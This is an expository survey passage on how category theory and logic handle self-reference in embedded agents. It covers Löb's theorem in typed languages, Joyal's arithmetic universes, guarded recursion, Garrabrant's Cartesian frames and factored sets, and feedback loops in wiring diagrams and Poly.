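Gross and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of typed programs. If a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, then □X is the type of source code for programs of type X. An arrow from □X to X is an interpreter, because it takes source code and returns the value the code would produce. A language in which every program finishes and Löb's theorem holds can't have an interpreter for every type. If it did, it would have one for the empty type, which has no values. Löb's theorem would then give a program of that type, which is impossible.

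An agent written in such a language can store, copy and inspect its own source code, but it cannot have a general routine for running whatever code it reads. Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for Fω, a typed language, but Gross and his co-authors found that it does not contradict the theorem, because Fω's representation of programs has no separate code for types. The result therefore depends on both what a language can compute and how it represents itself.

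The paper, a functional pearl (a short paper meant to present a programming idea elegantly), formalises Löb's theorem in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. One version adds the theorem to a very small language as a basic operation and shows in twelve lines that the extended language is consistent if Agda is. A longer version derives the theorem from the assumption that programs can refer to their own source code. The last version constructs that self-reference from a function that puts quotation marks around code. Gross records in *lob* that an early formalisation began with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015.

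The twelve-line version shows that Löb's theorem is compatible with any language whose constructs can each be given a meaning without knowing what other constructs the language has. Adding more constructs of this kind therefore won't remove the obstacle to general self-trust. A designer would have to change the language in some other way, for instance by letting programs run forever.

### Giving up excluded middle

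At the summit, Hirsh traced Gödel's theorem to the assumption that every statement is either true or false. Heyting arithmetic is a fair test of this claim because it has the same axioms for whole numbers as Peano arithmetic but uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks that assumption.

The proof of Löb's theorem works unchanged in Heyting arithmetic. It combines implications and applies the three rules for □, without splitting into the cases "φ" and "not φ" or inferring φ from the falsity of its negation. The three rules also hold, since they depend on mechanical facts about proofs that Heyting arithmetic can check by calculation. For example, joining a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ gives a proof of ψ. Therefore, if Heyting arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. If everything it proves about whole numbers is true, it cannot refute its consistency either, so it is incomplete.

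This limit concerns which proofs a language can represent, and it does not depend on excluded middle. Gross and colleagues anticipate the objection that the result is unsurprising because intuitionistic logic deliberately leaves many statements undecided, so they state it differently. In Agda, whose logic is constructive, they prove that their small language contains no proof of a contradiction. They also prove that it would be contradictory for the language to contain a proof of this fact.

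### Joyal's arithmetic universes

André Joyal lectured on a categorical proof of incompleteness in 1973 but never published it, and for decades topos theorists knew it mainly from privately circulated notes. *Gödel's Incompleteness after Joyal* (van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2020) gives a written account of the proof and adds a sketch of Löb's theorem.

An arithmetic universe is a category with enough structure for elementary arithmetic. It has pairs, disjoint unions, quotients and lists, and its language can express "and", "or" and "there exists". It need not have function objects, and it has no general way to collect all the subsets of a set. Joyal constructed the smallest arithmetic universe, U, in three stages. He began with the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. He then added the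 subsets these functions can decide, and finally the quotients.

These stages use only lists and recursion, so one can repeat them inside U. This gives a second arithmetic universe, U′, inside the first. Each object A of U has a counterpart A′ in U′, and □A is the collection of arrows from the one-element object of U′ to A′. If A is a proposition, these arrows are its formal proofs. When Emmy has a complete model of her own reasoning, she is in a similar position to U.

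The whole numbers in U index all the formulas in U′ with one free variable, and the diagonal argument then produces Gödel's sentence as before. If the sentence were provable or refutable, true and false would be equal in U′. The proof of the second theorem shows that U cannot prove that true and false are different in U′, so U cannot prove that its copy is consistent.

Joyal re-proves Gödel's theorems in a much weaker setting than the toposes and Cartesian closed categories of the earlier examples. This supports the sceptic, because the obstacle arises even in a universe without function objects if it contains a model of itself.

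The categorical version does add something to our understanding of □. In Peano arithmetic, a claim need not imply its own provability. If every claim did, a consistent Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. In U, however, every A has an arrow to □A. Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel explain that this is not a contradiction, because stating consistency requires a negation, so no single formula of U can state it. The formulas of U are more like "this program halts", and if a program halts, a record of its run can be turned into a proof that it does. For such claims, Emmy can always count on truth leading to proof, but she still lacks the direction she needs, from proof to truth.

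In such a minimal setting, □φ → φ is hard to state. Arithmetic universes lack function objects and so have no single notion of implication, which is why van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel mostly work with containment of one proposition in another. They leave open whether Löb's theorem holds for other notions of implication. Constructing U′ is also laborious, and they rely largely on a master's thesis by Alan Morrison for the details. Joyal's method replaces Gödel's work of coding formulas as numbers with the work of rebuilding the universe inside itself.

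### Truth by stages

A different categorical setting, the topos of trees, makes one kind of self-reference completely safe. *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues, 2012) used it to give meanings to programs that refer to themselves. Each object in this topos describes what one can observe of a thing in one step, in two steps, and so on. For example, an endless list of numbers appears at stage n as its first n entries.

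Truth also comes in stages. Suppose a program crashes on its fourth step. Its first three steps are consistent with the claim that it never crashes, so that claim holds at stages 1, 2 and 3 and has truth value 3. A claim that holds at one stage also holds at all earlier ones, so the number of stages at which it holds determines its truth value. A value of 0 means false, and ∞ means true.

The later operator ▷ turns p into the claim that p holds after one step. At stage 1 only one step remains, and after it no time is left in which p could fail, so ▷p holds automatically. At stage n + 1, ▷p holds exactly when p holds at stage n. So ▷ adds one stage, turning 3 into 4 and false into 1, but leaves ∞ unchanged.

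The negation of p holds at a stage only if p fails there and at every smaller stage. So "not p" is true if p is 0 and false otherwise. The ordinary liar sentence, p = not p, therefore has no solution here either. The guarded liar is the sentence p = not ▷p, which refers to itself only under ▷. We can solve it by trying each possible value.

| p | ▷p | not ▷p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false) | 1 | 0 (false) |
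| 1 | 2 | 0 (false) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 (false) |
| Any larger finite n | n + 1 | 0 (false) |
| ∞ (true) | ∞ | 0 (false) |

The first and last columns agree only in the top row, so the only solution is "false".

Birkedal and his co-authors proved that every guarded definition has exactly one solution. At stage 1 the part under ▷ contributes no information, so the definition determines the value there without depending on it. The value at stage 2 then depends only on the value at stage 1, and so on. For example, every truth value satisfies p = p, but only "true" satisfies p = ▷p, because no finite number equals itself plus one.

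The guarded liar is a less impressive success than it first appears. It gets a definite truth value largely because the denial it uses can never be true. Every claim of the form ▷p holds at stage 1 and so cannot be denied outright, which is why the last column of the table is always false.

### A complete table with a delay

The same theory gives a population of agents in which every policy has a code. Birkedal and colleagues proved that types, like claims, can have guarded definitions, and that each such definition has one solution up to isomorphism. They needed this result for a programming language whose memory can store programs. For Emmy's purposes, we can define a type X whose members are policies on X that become available one stage later. Each policy outputs a truth value, where "true" means that the agent helps.

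Every policy f on X then has a code in X, but looking up the code gives ▷f instead of f. For the contrary policy, let p be the truth value of "the contrary policy helps on seeing its own code". Looking up this entry gives ▷p, and the policy negates the result, so p = not ▷p. This is the guarded liar, so p is false and the policy does not help.

Lawvere's theorem still holds in the topos of trees. Since ordinary negation has no fixed point, no table without a delay can give a code to every policy of this kind. The topos avoids the contradiction because agents can read their codes only after a delay, whereas a reflective oracle avoids it by randomising.

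### What an agent gains

The operators □ and ▷ look alike because both obey Löb's rule, but they differ in what else one can infer.

| | □φ: "T proves φ" | ▷φ: "φ at the next stage" |
|---|---|---|
| If we can prove that it implies φ, we can prove φ | Yes | Yes |
| φ implies it | Not always | Always |
| It implies φ | Not always | Not always |
| A sentence p equivalent to "not □p" or "not ▷p" | True but unprovable, if T is consistent | False |

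We can check Löb's rule for ▷ with numbers. An implication is true if its first part lasts for no more stages than its second part, and otherwise it has the value of the second part. If φ has the value 3, then ▷φ has the value 4, so ▷φ → φ has the value 3. Similarly, ▷φ → φ has the same value as φ whenever that value is finite, so ▷φ → φ is true only if φ is true.

In practice, this lets Emmy define her behaviour at one stage in terms of her behaviour at another, and be certain that the definition describes exactly one way of behaving. For example, if she helps on the first day and then always does the opposite of what she did the day before, she will alternate between helping and refusing.

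Löb's rule for ▷ also lets her reason about a long line of successors. To show that the whole line is safe, it is enough to show that each agent is safe if the agents after it are safe. This is very close to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. But safety in this sense can be a weak guarantee. In the programming language that Birkedal and colleagues study, a program meets its specification if it never goes wrong and any result it returns is correct. A program that loops forever without an error therefore meets every such specification, and a successor that never did anything would count as safe for the same reason.

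A larger problem is that Emmy still has to show that each agent is safe if the later ones are. Each agent takes an action because T proves the action safe, so she has to show that actions T proves safe are safe, which requires □φ → φ. The ▷ operator cannot replace □ here because it indicates the stage at which a claim holds, not whether anyone has proved it.

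## Cartesian frames and the choice of boundary

An agent that looks for proofs that its actions are safe needs a list of actions. Emmy has no such list until someone separates what she can choose from everything else, which is the boundary difficulty. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) objects that traditional models take the agent and the environment as given, with a stable flow of inputs and outputs between them, and describe the world with a single fixed set of variables. His alternative keeps a Cartesian boundary but treats it as one of many ways to divide the same world. For example, we can treat a football player as an agent whose environment includes her teammates, or treat the whole team as one agent.

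### The umbrella table

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world a · e to each a in A and e in E. If the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Garrabrant's main example is about an agent with an umbrella.

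| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry the umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it at home** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry it only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry it only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that cannot see the weather has only the first two rows. An agent that checks the weather before going out has all four. Each row is a complete way of behaving, so the frame has no separate list of inputs and outputs. Garrabrant recovers versions of both from the pattern of worlds in the table. He treats a property of the world as a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains, and defines four abilities:

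- The agent can **ensure** a property if every world in some row has it.
- The agent can **prevent** a property if no world in some row has it.
- The agent can **control** a property if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- The agent can **observe** a property if, for any two rows a and b, some row matches a wherever its own world has the property and matches b wherever its own world lacks it.

The definition of observing means that the agent can follow any plan of the form "if it rains do a, otherwise do b". It does not refer to sensors. The agent that can't see the weather controls whether it carries the umbrella and observes nothing, apart from trivial properties that hold in every world or in none. The agent that checks the weather can observe whether it rains. Like the first agent, it controls whether it carries the umbrella, but it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather.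 Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), list every case. The four worlds have 16 possible properties, of which the first agent can ensure seven and the second can ensure nine.

Garrabrant points out that the table fits two opposite views of which actions are basic equally well. In the more intuitive view, carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home are basic, and the other two rows are plans built from them. In the other, "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" are basic, and always carrying the umbrella is the conditional plan of matching in rain and mismatching in sun.

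The definitions also have odd consequences. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all four rows contain the same meteor world. The agent now controls nothing, because any property it can ensure must hold in the meteor world and any property it can prevent must fail there. Yet it can observe whether the meteor strikes, because its plan for that case makes no difference. To get the sensible answer, we have to assume there is no meteor, which removes the column.

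### Observation and control exclude each other

Garrabrant proved that if the environment has at least one option, the agent cannot both control and observe the same property.

To see why, suppose an agent could do both for some property S. Since it can prevent S, some row a has only worlds that lack S. Since it can ensure S, some row b has only worlds that have S. If it could observe S, there would also be a row c that matches a in every column where c's world has S, and matches b in every column where c's world lacks S. Now pick any column. If c's world in that column has S, it is the same as a's world, which lacks S. If c's world lacks S, it is the same as b's world, which has S. Both cases are contradictory, so c cannot exist.

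The proof uses a column, which is why the environment must have an option. It also shows the stronger result that an agent can observe a property only if each column determines it, regardless of what the agent chooses. This condition is not sufficient. In the two-row umbrella table, the column also determines whether it rains, but the agent cannot observe the rain because it lacks the conditional rows.

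Row c is the contrary policy from Lawvere's theorem, since S would have to hold in its own world exactly when S does not hold there. Garrabrant makes this connection when he says that an agent with too much control could "diagonalize against the observables". Suppose a prediction of whether Emmy will help is correct in every possible world. Then the worlds where the prediction is "help" are exactly the worlds where she helps, so these are the same property. If she controls whether she helps, then by the theorem she cannot observe the prediction.

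We can also treat the table of Ada, Ben and Cai as a frame in which the environment chooses whose description the agent sees. Each column contains both actions, so an agent that could observe whose description it was seeing would need a row for each of the eight possible policies. A table with eight rows and three columns can exist, but giving each of those policies a description adds columns, which again increases the number of rows needed. A finite population of this kind can therefore never fully observe its own members.

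These results support the sceptic, since the diagonal limitation reappears in a formalism designed for embedded agents. They also use only sets and tables. Category theory becomes useful for comparing different frames.

### Comparing and combining frames

Let C be a frame with options A and E, and let D be a frame over the same worlds with options B and F and the rule ⋆. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

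a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g translates an option of C's agent into an option of D's agent, and h translates an environment that D's agent might face into one that C's agent might face. Pairing the original option with the translated environment must give the same world as pairing the translated option with the original environment. A morphism therefore works as an interface that lets C's agent act in D's environment, and Garrabrant takes its existence to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

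There is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row one, which sends each option to itself and leaves the weather unchanged. There is none in the other direction, because it would have to match rain with rain and sun with sun, and the two-row frame has no row for carrying the umbrella only if it rains.

With these morphisms, the frames over W form a category. Its objects are exactly Chu spaces, which category theorists had studied since the 1970s. Garrabrant renamed them because he had a particular interpretation in mind. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presented part of the theory to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames* (2021). They needed the existing mathematics to say when two frames describe the same situation and to build new frames from old ones.

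Two frames are equivalent if they become the same, up to relabelling, once duplicate rows and duplicate columns are deleted. This matters most when the description of the world becomes coarser. For example, suppose we stop recording the umbrella and the weather and record only whether the agent gets wet, which happens only if it has no umbrella in the rain. The two-row frame becomes:

| | Rain | Sun |
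|---|---|---|
| **Carry the umbrella** | dry | dry |
| **Leave it at home** | wet | dry |

In the four-row frame, "carry it only if it rains" now duplicates "carry the umbrella", and "carry it only if it is sunny" duplicates "leave it at home". Deleting the duplicates leaves the same table. So if we describe the world only by whether the agent stays dry, the agent that can see the weather is equivalent to the one that cannot, and neither observes anything. What an agent observes depends on both the agent and how finely we describe its world.

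Coarsening is a functor, so any morphism between detailed frames is still a morphism between the coarse ones. An agent that is at least as strong as another remains so however much detail we leave out. This helps with the size difficulty, because Emmy can reason about her options in a coarse description and know that such comparisons carry over to still coarser ones. But she needs someone to provide the map from detailed worlds to coarse ones, as she did with the parity model of a counter. Garrabrant and his co-authors connect this with a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also best in a more detailed one. We can state his question exactly using frames, but we still don't have the guarantee.

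The category also has standard ways of combining objects. Take one frame in which it always rains and another in which it is always sunny, each with the options of carrying the umbrella or leaving it at home. In their categorical product, the agent chooses one option for each frame, and the environment chooses which frame is real. The resulting table has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns, and it is the table for the agent that can see the weather. An agent that can observe which case it is in thus amounts to two agents that can't, each prepared for a different case. The general definition of a product already determines this operation, so nobody had to invent it for agents.

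Another operation, the tensor, combines two agents into a team that can do whatever the two can do together. Garrabrant notes that these operations closely match those of linear logic, which restricts copying. But the match concerns ways of combining frames and doesn't prevent an agent inside a frame from copying a description of itself, so the diagonal argument still applies.

### One definition of a subagent

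Game theorists divide the world into players and everything else, but they have no simple way to describe one player who is part of another. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines this relation in a way that covers two apparently different cases: a member is part of a team, and an agent that has made a commitment is part of the agent it was before.

The definition uses a frame ⊥, in which the agent picks a world and the environment has one option. Each column of a frame C gives a morphism from C to ⊥, because once the environment is fixed, each of the agent's options leads to a particular world. There are no other morphisms from C to ⊥. Garrabrant calls C a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be split into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. So whatever environment C's agent faces, its choice can affect the world through the choice of D's agent.

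A commitment deletes rows. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give the example of a driver who rates her journeys. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, the highway is always worth 5, and a country road is always worth 6. With all three roads available, she can ensure a journey worth at least 6. If she commits not to take the country road, she can ensure only 5. The committed driver is a subagent of the original one, since the original driver already had every option she has.

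If we treat one team member as the agent, the rest of the team becomes part of the environment. Suppose Alice leads a team of two that has to order a dessert, and she can delegate the decision to Bob.

| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Order cake** | cake | cake |
| **Order pie** | pie | pie |
| **Let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

The team has two options, cake and pie, and faces a single environment, because Bob's preference is now internal to it. Alice is a subagent of the team, as one would expect, but the team is also a subagent of Alice. If she commits to deciding for herself, her table loses its third row and its two columns become identical. Removing the duplicate column leaves the team's table, so the team is equivalent to a committed version of Alice and therefore a subagent of her. Yet Alice's original frame is not equivalent to the team's. The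 subagent relation is thus looser than the ordinary relation of part to whole, and anyone using it to study the parts difficulty has to allow for such cases.

The two kinds of subagent can still be separated when the difference matters. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, classes commitments as additive subagents and team members as multiplicative ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation breaks down into one of each kind, so if C is a subagent of D, then D can make a commitment such that C is a member of the committed team.

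The short categorical definition is part of Garrabrant's argument that commitment and membership are one concept. He says early drafts of *Embedded Agency* used "subagent" in the titles of the sections on both robust delegation and subsystem alignment. He chose the definition because it fitted the cases he cared about; it did not follow automatically from category theory. A commenter on his post with experience in the field pointed out that category theorists already have a standard notion of a subobject, which appears to be strictly stronger than Garrabrant's. The committed agent meets the standard definition, but some of his subagents do not.

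A frame also leaves out a subagent's goals, which were the original cause for concern. It can show which houses the house-building agent's stairs subprogram can bring about, but not that the subprogram optimises only for stairs. Garrabrant and his co-authors listed the alignment of subagents' values with those of the whole as a question for later work. They expected utilities to be fairly easy to add, and also hoped for a theory with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong showed how to treat Cartesian frames as examples of his generalised models, which also form a category, and spoke about the connection at the Topos Institute summit.

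### What a frame takes for granted

The two robots that run the same code are a good test of how far frames resolve the boundary difficulty. Each must decide whether to help the other. One frame treats the twin's choice as part of the environment:

| | Twin helps | Twin refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | both help | only this robot helps |
| **Refuse** | only the twin helps | both refuse |

In another frame, the robot's decision settles both choices. This frame has a single column, in which "help" leads to the world where both help and "refuse" leads to the world where both refuse. Here the robot controls what its twin does, which it cannot do in the first frame.

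Now suppose that helping lowers a robot's own payoff by 1 and raises the other robot's by 3. In the two-column frame, refusing is better by 1 whatever the twin does, but in the one-column frame, helping yields 2 and refusing yields 0. What the robot should do therefore depends on the choice of frame.

The theory describes both frames exactly and shows that there is no morphism between them in either direction, so neither agent is a weaker version of the other. Earlier models fixed the boundary in advance, and Garrabrant's achievement is to let us vary it and reason about it. But the theory doesn't determine which frame the robot should use, which was the original question. Whoever writes down the table still has to choose the boundary.

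Frames also take free choice as basic. Garrabrant writes that the theory is about what agents could do, and that facts about what they actually do might be added later. This makes it hard to apply a frame directly to deterministic physics. A complete physical description that includes Emmy's brain allows only one course of events, so the table shrinks to one row and one column. By the definitions above, she then observes everything and controls nothing. A frame with several rows describes her situation as she sees it while deliberating.

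While she deliberates, she also needs to know what would happen if she took an option that she will in fact reject, which is the problem that appeared as 0/0 in decision theory. A frame has a world in every cell of every row, including the rows she will not choose, so it takes the answer as given. The agent in a frame may be made of parts or belong to a larger agent, but it need not contain a model of itself. To study an agent that reasons about its own reasoning, one has to put the relevant descriptions into the rows and columns, and then Lawvere's theorem applies as usual.

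### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant was dissatisfied with the framework for a related reason. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he said that the function from agent and environment options to worlds should be derived from something more basic, but the theory treated it as a starting point. The product A × E particularly bothered him. It assumes that the agent's option and the environment's can each change while the other stays fixed, which is in doubt for the twin robots.

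Trying to derive this independence led him to finite factored sets, the subject of his talk at the 2021 summit. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wants a reasoner to infer how the world divides into variables instead of starting from a given division. He also uses factored sets to define time. The factors are the variables taken as basic, and the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. Take the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 again. If the factors are the first digit and the second digit, whether the digits match depends on both factors, so it comes after each digit. If the factors are instead the first digit and whether the digits match, the second digit comes last. The histories of two variables share no factors if and only if the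 variables are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent.

Statistical data can then favour one choice of factors over another. In the interview, Garrabrant gave the example of a number that is either 0 or 1 and either green or blue. One could describe it by its value and colour, or by its value and whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. Suppose the colour is independent of the value and is green 80% of the time. Then 80% of the zeros are grue but only 20% of the ones are, so grueness depends on the value, and colour is the better factor. If green and blue were equally common, grueness would also be independent of the value, and this test could not favour either description. Cartesian frames have no comparable way to choose between boundaries using evidence.

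The published theory doesn't use category theory. It relies mainly on sets and partitions, and many of its central results require the sets to be finite. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that much of the work could be category theory, Garrabrant agreed and said he had already worked out a good deal of the categorical version. He left it out because he trusted his taste in category theory less and kept changing the definitions, which stopped him from finishing. He also didn't want to require extra background from readers when the theory needed so little.

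His other reason was that the sequence giving the number of factorisations for a set of each size was, surprisingly, missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of some 300,000 sequences. A set of four elements has four factorisations, and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant took the sequence's absence as objective evidence that he had found something new, and he added it in April 2021. He listed converting the theory to category theory among the projects he would like other people to take up.

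Finite factored sets are also meant to help with self-reference. An agent's prediction of its own action affects the action, which seems to create a loop in time. Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by treating the prediction as a coarse version of the action. In a factored set, a coarse description never comes later than a detailed one, so the prediction can come first. He accepted that the prediction has to leave something out, because an agent cannot contain a full simulation of itself and could act against a prediction it could read. This approach seems right for predictions that omit details, but an agent that acts against its prediction needs only one bit of information, such as whether it will help or refuse, and a coarser prediction can still include that bit.

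Some of the theory of frames carries over to the new setting. Garrabrant translates the definition of a subagent by requiring that, once we know what the larger agent does, learning what the smaller one does tells us nothing more about the world. A department that affects the outside world only through its company's official decisions would be a subagent of the company in this sense. The condition is symmetric, though, so swapping the department and the outside world doesn't change whether it holds. Garrabrant thought the translation might have lost something. He also said in the AXRP interview that he felt more confused about how to define an agent with factored sets than he had been before.

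## Systems wired together and what a feedback loop requires

A Cartesian frame gives the world that results from one choice by the agent and one by the environment. It does not represent time, so it cannot describe a room that warms up over an hour or an agent that learns from its mistakes. Category theorists who study changing systems begin with interfaces. Libkind and Myers (2025) list the ideas this work shares in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. A system interacts with its environment only through its interface, so a description of the environment needs to include nothing else about the system. A wiring diagram connects the interfaces of several systems to form a larger system with its own interface. In such a diagram, an agent and its environment are two boxes connected by wires, inside a larger box that represents the world.

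### A thermostat and a room

The simplest boxes are Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs and two functions:

- The **output function** goes from S to O and gives the output for each state.
- The **update function** goes from S × I to S and gives the next state for each state and input.

For example, suppose a room has five states, the whole-degree temperatures from 17 to 21, and outputs its temperature. Its input is "on" or "off". "On" warms the room by one degree and "off" cools it by one, but the temperature never leaves that range. A thermostat has the states "on" and "off", outputs its state and takes a temperature as input. It switches on at 18 or below, switches off at 20 or above, and stays as it is at 19.

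Now connect each machine's output to the other's input, and start with the room at 18 and the thermostat off.

| Step | Room | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | off |
| 1 | 17 | on |
| 2 | 18 | on |
| 3 | 19 | on |
| 4 | 20 | on |
| 5 | 21 | off |

Both machines update at the same moment. In the last step the thermostat reads 20 and switches off, but the room is still responding to "on", so its temperature reaches 21. After three more steps both machines are back in their starting states, and the cycle repeats.

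The loop can never get stuck on a contradiction. Suppose the room is in state s and the thermostat in state t. Their outputs, o(s) and p(t), depend only on these states, so both outputs are available before either machine updates. If u and v are the update functions, the next pair of states is

(u(s, p(t)), v(t, o(s))).

Nothing in this formula refers to the next states, so there is no equation to solve. The same holds for any two Moore machines whose inputs and outputs match. The room does influence itself through the thermostat, but only after two steps. The reading of 20 at step 4 switches the thermostat off at step 5, and this cools the room at step 6.

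### A gate with no delay

A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose it has no internal state, responds instantly, and its output feeds into its own input. Then the value x on the wire must satisfy x = not x, which is impossible for both 0 and 1.

A ring of two such gates has the opposite problem. One wire can carry 0 and the other 1, or the other way round, and the diagram doesn't determine which. Engineers use rings like this to store a bit, whose value depends on what happened to the ring earlier. A description without states leaves out that history.

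Real gates take time to respond and pass through voltages between 0 and 1. A ring of five NOT gates will usually oscillate, while a single gate connected to itself may settle at an intermediate voltage. The oscillation resembles the delay that the later operator imposes, and the intermediate voltage resembles the reflective oracle's answer of one half. Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, a talk to the Active Inference Institute, builds the delay into the theory by treating even a logic gate as a system with a state, which depends only on the latest input. A NOT gate connected to itself then alternates between 0 and 1.

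But suppose one Moore machine outputs a guess about whether Emmy will help at the next step, and Emmy reads the guess and does the opposite. Because of the delay, this loop can run, but every guess is wrong. If we require the guess to equal the action it helps to cause, we get x = not x again. Wiring Moore machines together therefore ensures that something happens at each step, but not that anyone inside the loop can predict it, as the mapmaker wanted to.

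### The theorem about traces

Category theorists also have a theory of loops without delay, based on an operation called a trace. A trace takes an arrow with inputs A and X and outputs B and X, and connects the output X to the input X, which leaves an arrow from A to B. The operation must obey rules that make diagrams reliable. For instance, moving a box from one end of the looped wire to the other must not change the result.

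A Conway operator solves equations. It takes an arrow f from A × X to X and returns an arrow f† from A to X such that

f†(a) = f(a, f†(a)).

So for each a, f†(a) is a fixed point of f with a held constant. The operator also has to obey consistency rules. For example, solving two linked equations together must give the same result as solving one and substituting the answer into the other.

**The Hasegawa–Hyland theorem.** A category with products has a trace if and only if it has a Conway operator.

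In *Recursion from cyclic sharing* (1997), Hasegawa was studying programs that recurse efficiently by using data structures that point back to themselves. Martin Hyland found the theorem independently, according to *A Domain Semantics for Higher-Order Recursive Processes* (2020). *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) also credits Stephen Bloom and Zoltán Ésik, and Gheorghe Ştefănescu.

Each operation can be built from the other. Given a trace and an arrow f from A × X to X, we copy the output of f, feed one copy back into f and keep the other. The copy we keep equals the value x on the loop, which satisfies x = f(a, x), so it is a fixed point. In the other direction, given a Conway operator and an arrow f from A × X to B × X, we apply the operator to the part of f that outputs X. This gives the value on the looped wire, which we put into f along with a to get the output in B.

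The first construction needs the diagonal map, as Lawvere's proof did. A category with products can therefore have a trace only if every arrow from an object to itself has a fixed point. nLab's *fixed point operator* describes fixed point operators as modelling this property. The NOT gate has no fixed point, so ordinary sets and functions have no trace of this kind.

Scott's domains do have a trace. To find the value on a loop, we start with ⊥ (no information) and apply the arrow repeatedly. Take an OR gate whose output returns to one of its inputs, with a on the other input, so that x = a or x. If a is 1, the gate outputs 1 even when its other input is ⊥, so the value goes from ⊥ to 1 and stays there. If a is 0, the value stays at ⊥, even though 0 and 1 would both be consistent. The value on the NOT gate's loop also stays at ⊥. The trace always gives a value, but when a loop has several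 solutions it gives the one with the least information.

This theorem mostly helps the sceptic. To claim that every instantaneous loop in a category with products has a value is to assume that every self-referential equation of this form has a solution, since drawing the loop doesn't provide one. *Traced Monads and Hopf Monads* (first author Hasegawa, 2022) describes the trace in this setting as capturing "the notion of feedback via fixed points".

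The theorem does help a designer see the alternatives. The designer can restrict the arrows, as Scott did, or put a delay in every loop. *Guard Your Daggers and Traces* (2013) proves a matching theorem for delayed loops, in which delayed traces correspond to fixed-point operators for delayed definitions. The designer can also give up products. André Joyal, Ross Street and Dominic Verity defined traces for monoidal categories in general, and matrices are a familiar example. We can write a function on {0, 1} as a table with a row for each input, a column for each output, and a 1 wherever the function sends that input to that output. Closing the loop adds up the diagonal entries, which counts the fixed points. The NOT gate gives 0, and two NOT gates in a row give 2. Every loop now has a result, but it is the number of consistent values rather than one of those values. A count of 0 would show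 an engineer that the circuit cannot work, but it doesn't give an agent anything to do.

### Interfaces and wirings that change

Unlike the room and the thermostat, Emmy has no fixed interface. Spivak starts from the fact that the inputs a system can receive may depend on what it is doing. A person receives less with their eyes closed, and a car in a tunnel gets no satellite signal. He calls a system's outward condition its position and writes an interface as a polynomial, with one term for each position. The exponent is the number of possible inputs in that position. So y⁵ + 62y³ + 2 describes an interface with one position that allows five inputs, 62 that allow three and two that allow none.

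The room's interface is 5y², since each of its five temperatures allows two inputs. The thermostat's is 2y⁵. If the thermostat also had a sleep mode in which it received no information, its interface would be 2y⁵ + y. Placing the room beside the original thermostat gives 10y¹⁰, because there are ten pairs of positions and ten pairs of inputs.

In Poly, the category of these polynomials, a wiring is an arrow. To close the loop, we need an arrow from 10y¹⁰ to y, which has one position and only one possible input, so that input carries no information. The arrow specifies which pair of inputs the room and thermostat receive in each of the ten positions. In the usual wiring, when the room is at 18 and the thermostat is off, the room receives "off" and the thermostat receives 18. There are 10¹⁰ arrows from 10y¹⁰ to y, including those in which the thermostat always reads the wrong temperature.

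A system can also output a wiring. For any two interfaces p and q, Poly has an interface [p, q] whose positions are the wirings from p to q and whose inputs are whatever flows through them. A system with this interface can rewire other systems in response to what passes between them. Spivak and Brandon Shapiro call a family of such systems a dynamic organisational structure. In their model of deep learning, the weights of a neural network are the wiring, and the error signal that flows back changes them. Their other examples are prediction markets, strategic games and, with Libkind, Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons grow stronger with use.

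Spivak made only a modest claim about agents, that he "would guess that active inference can somehow be another one" of these structures. He presented Poly as a system of accounting for interaction and set aside the question of what gives a living system its sense of direction.

Researchers in active inference usually separate an agent from its surroundings by a fixed set of variables called a Markov blanket. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) writes that current presentations give no canonical method for modelling an agent as it gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. Wentworth had made a similar point in the discussion under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, writing that he can count his car as part of himself while driving it.

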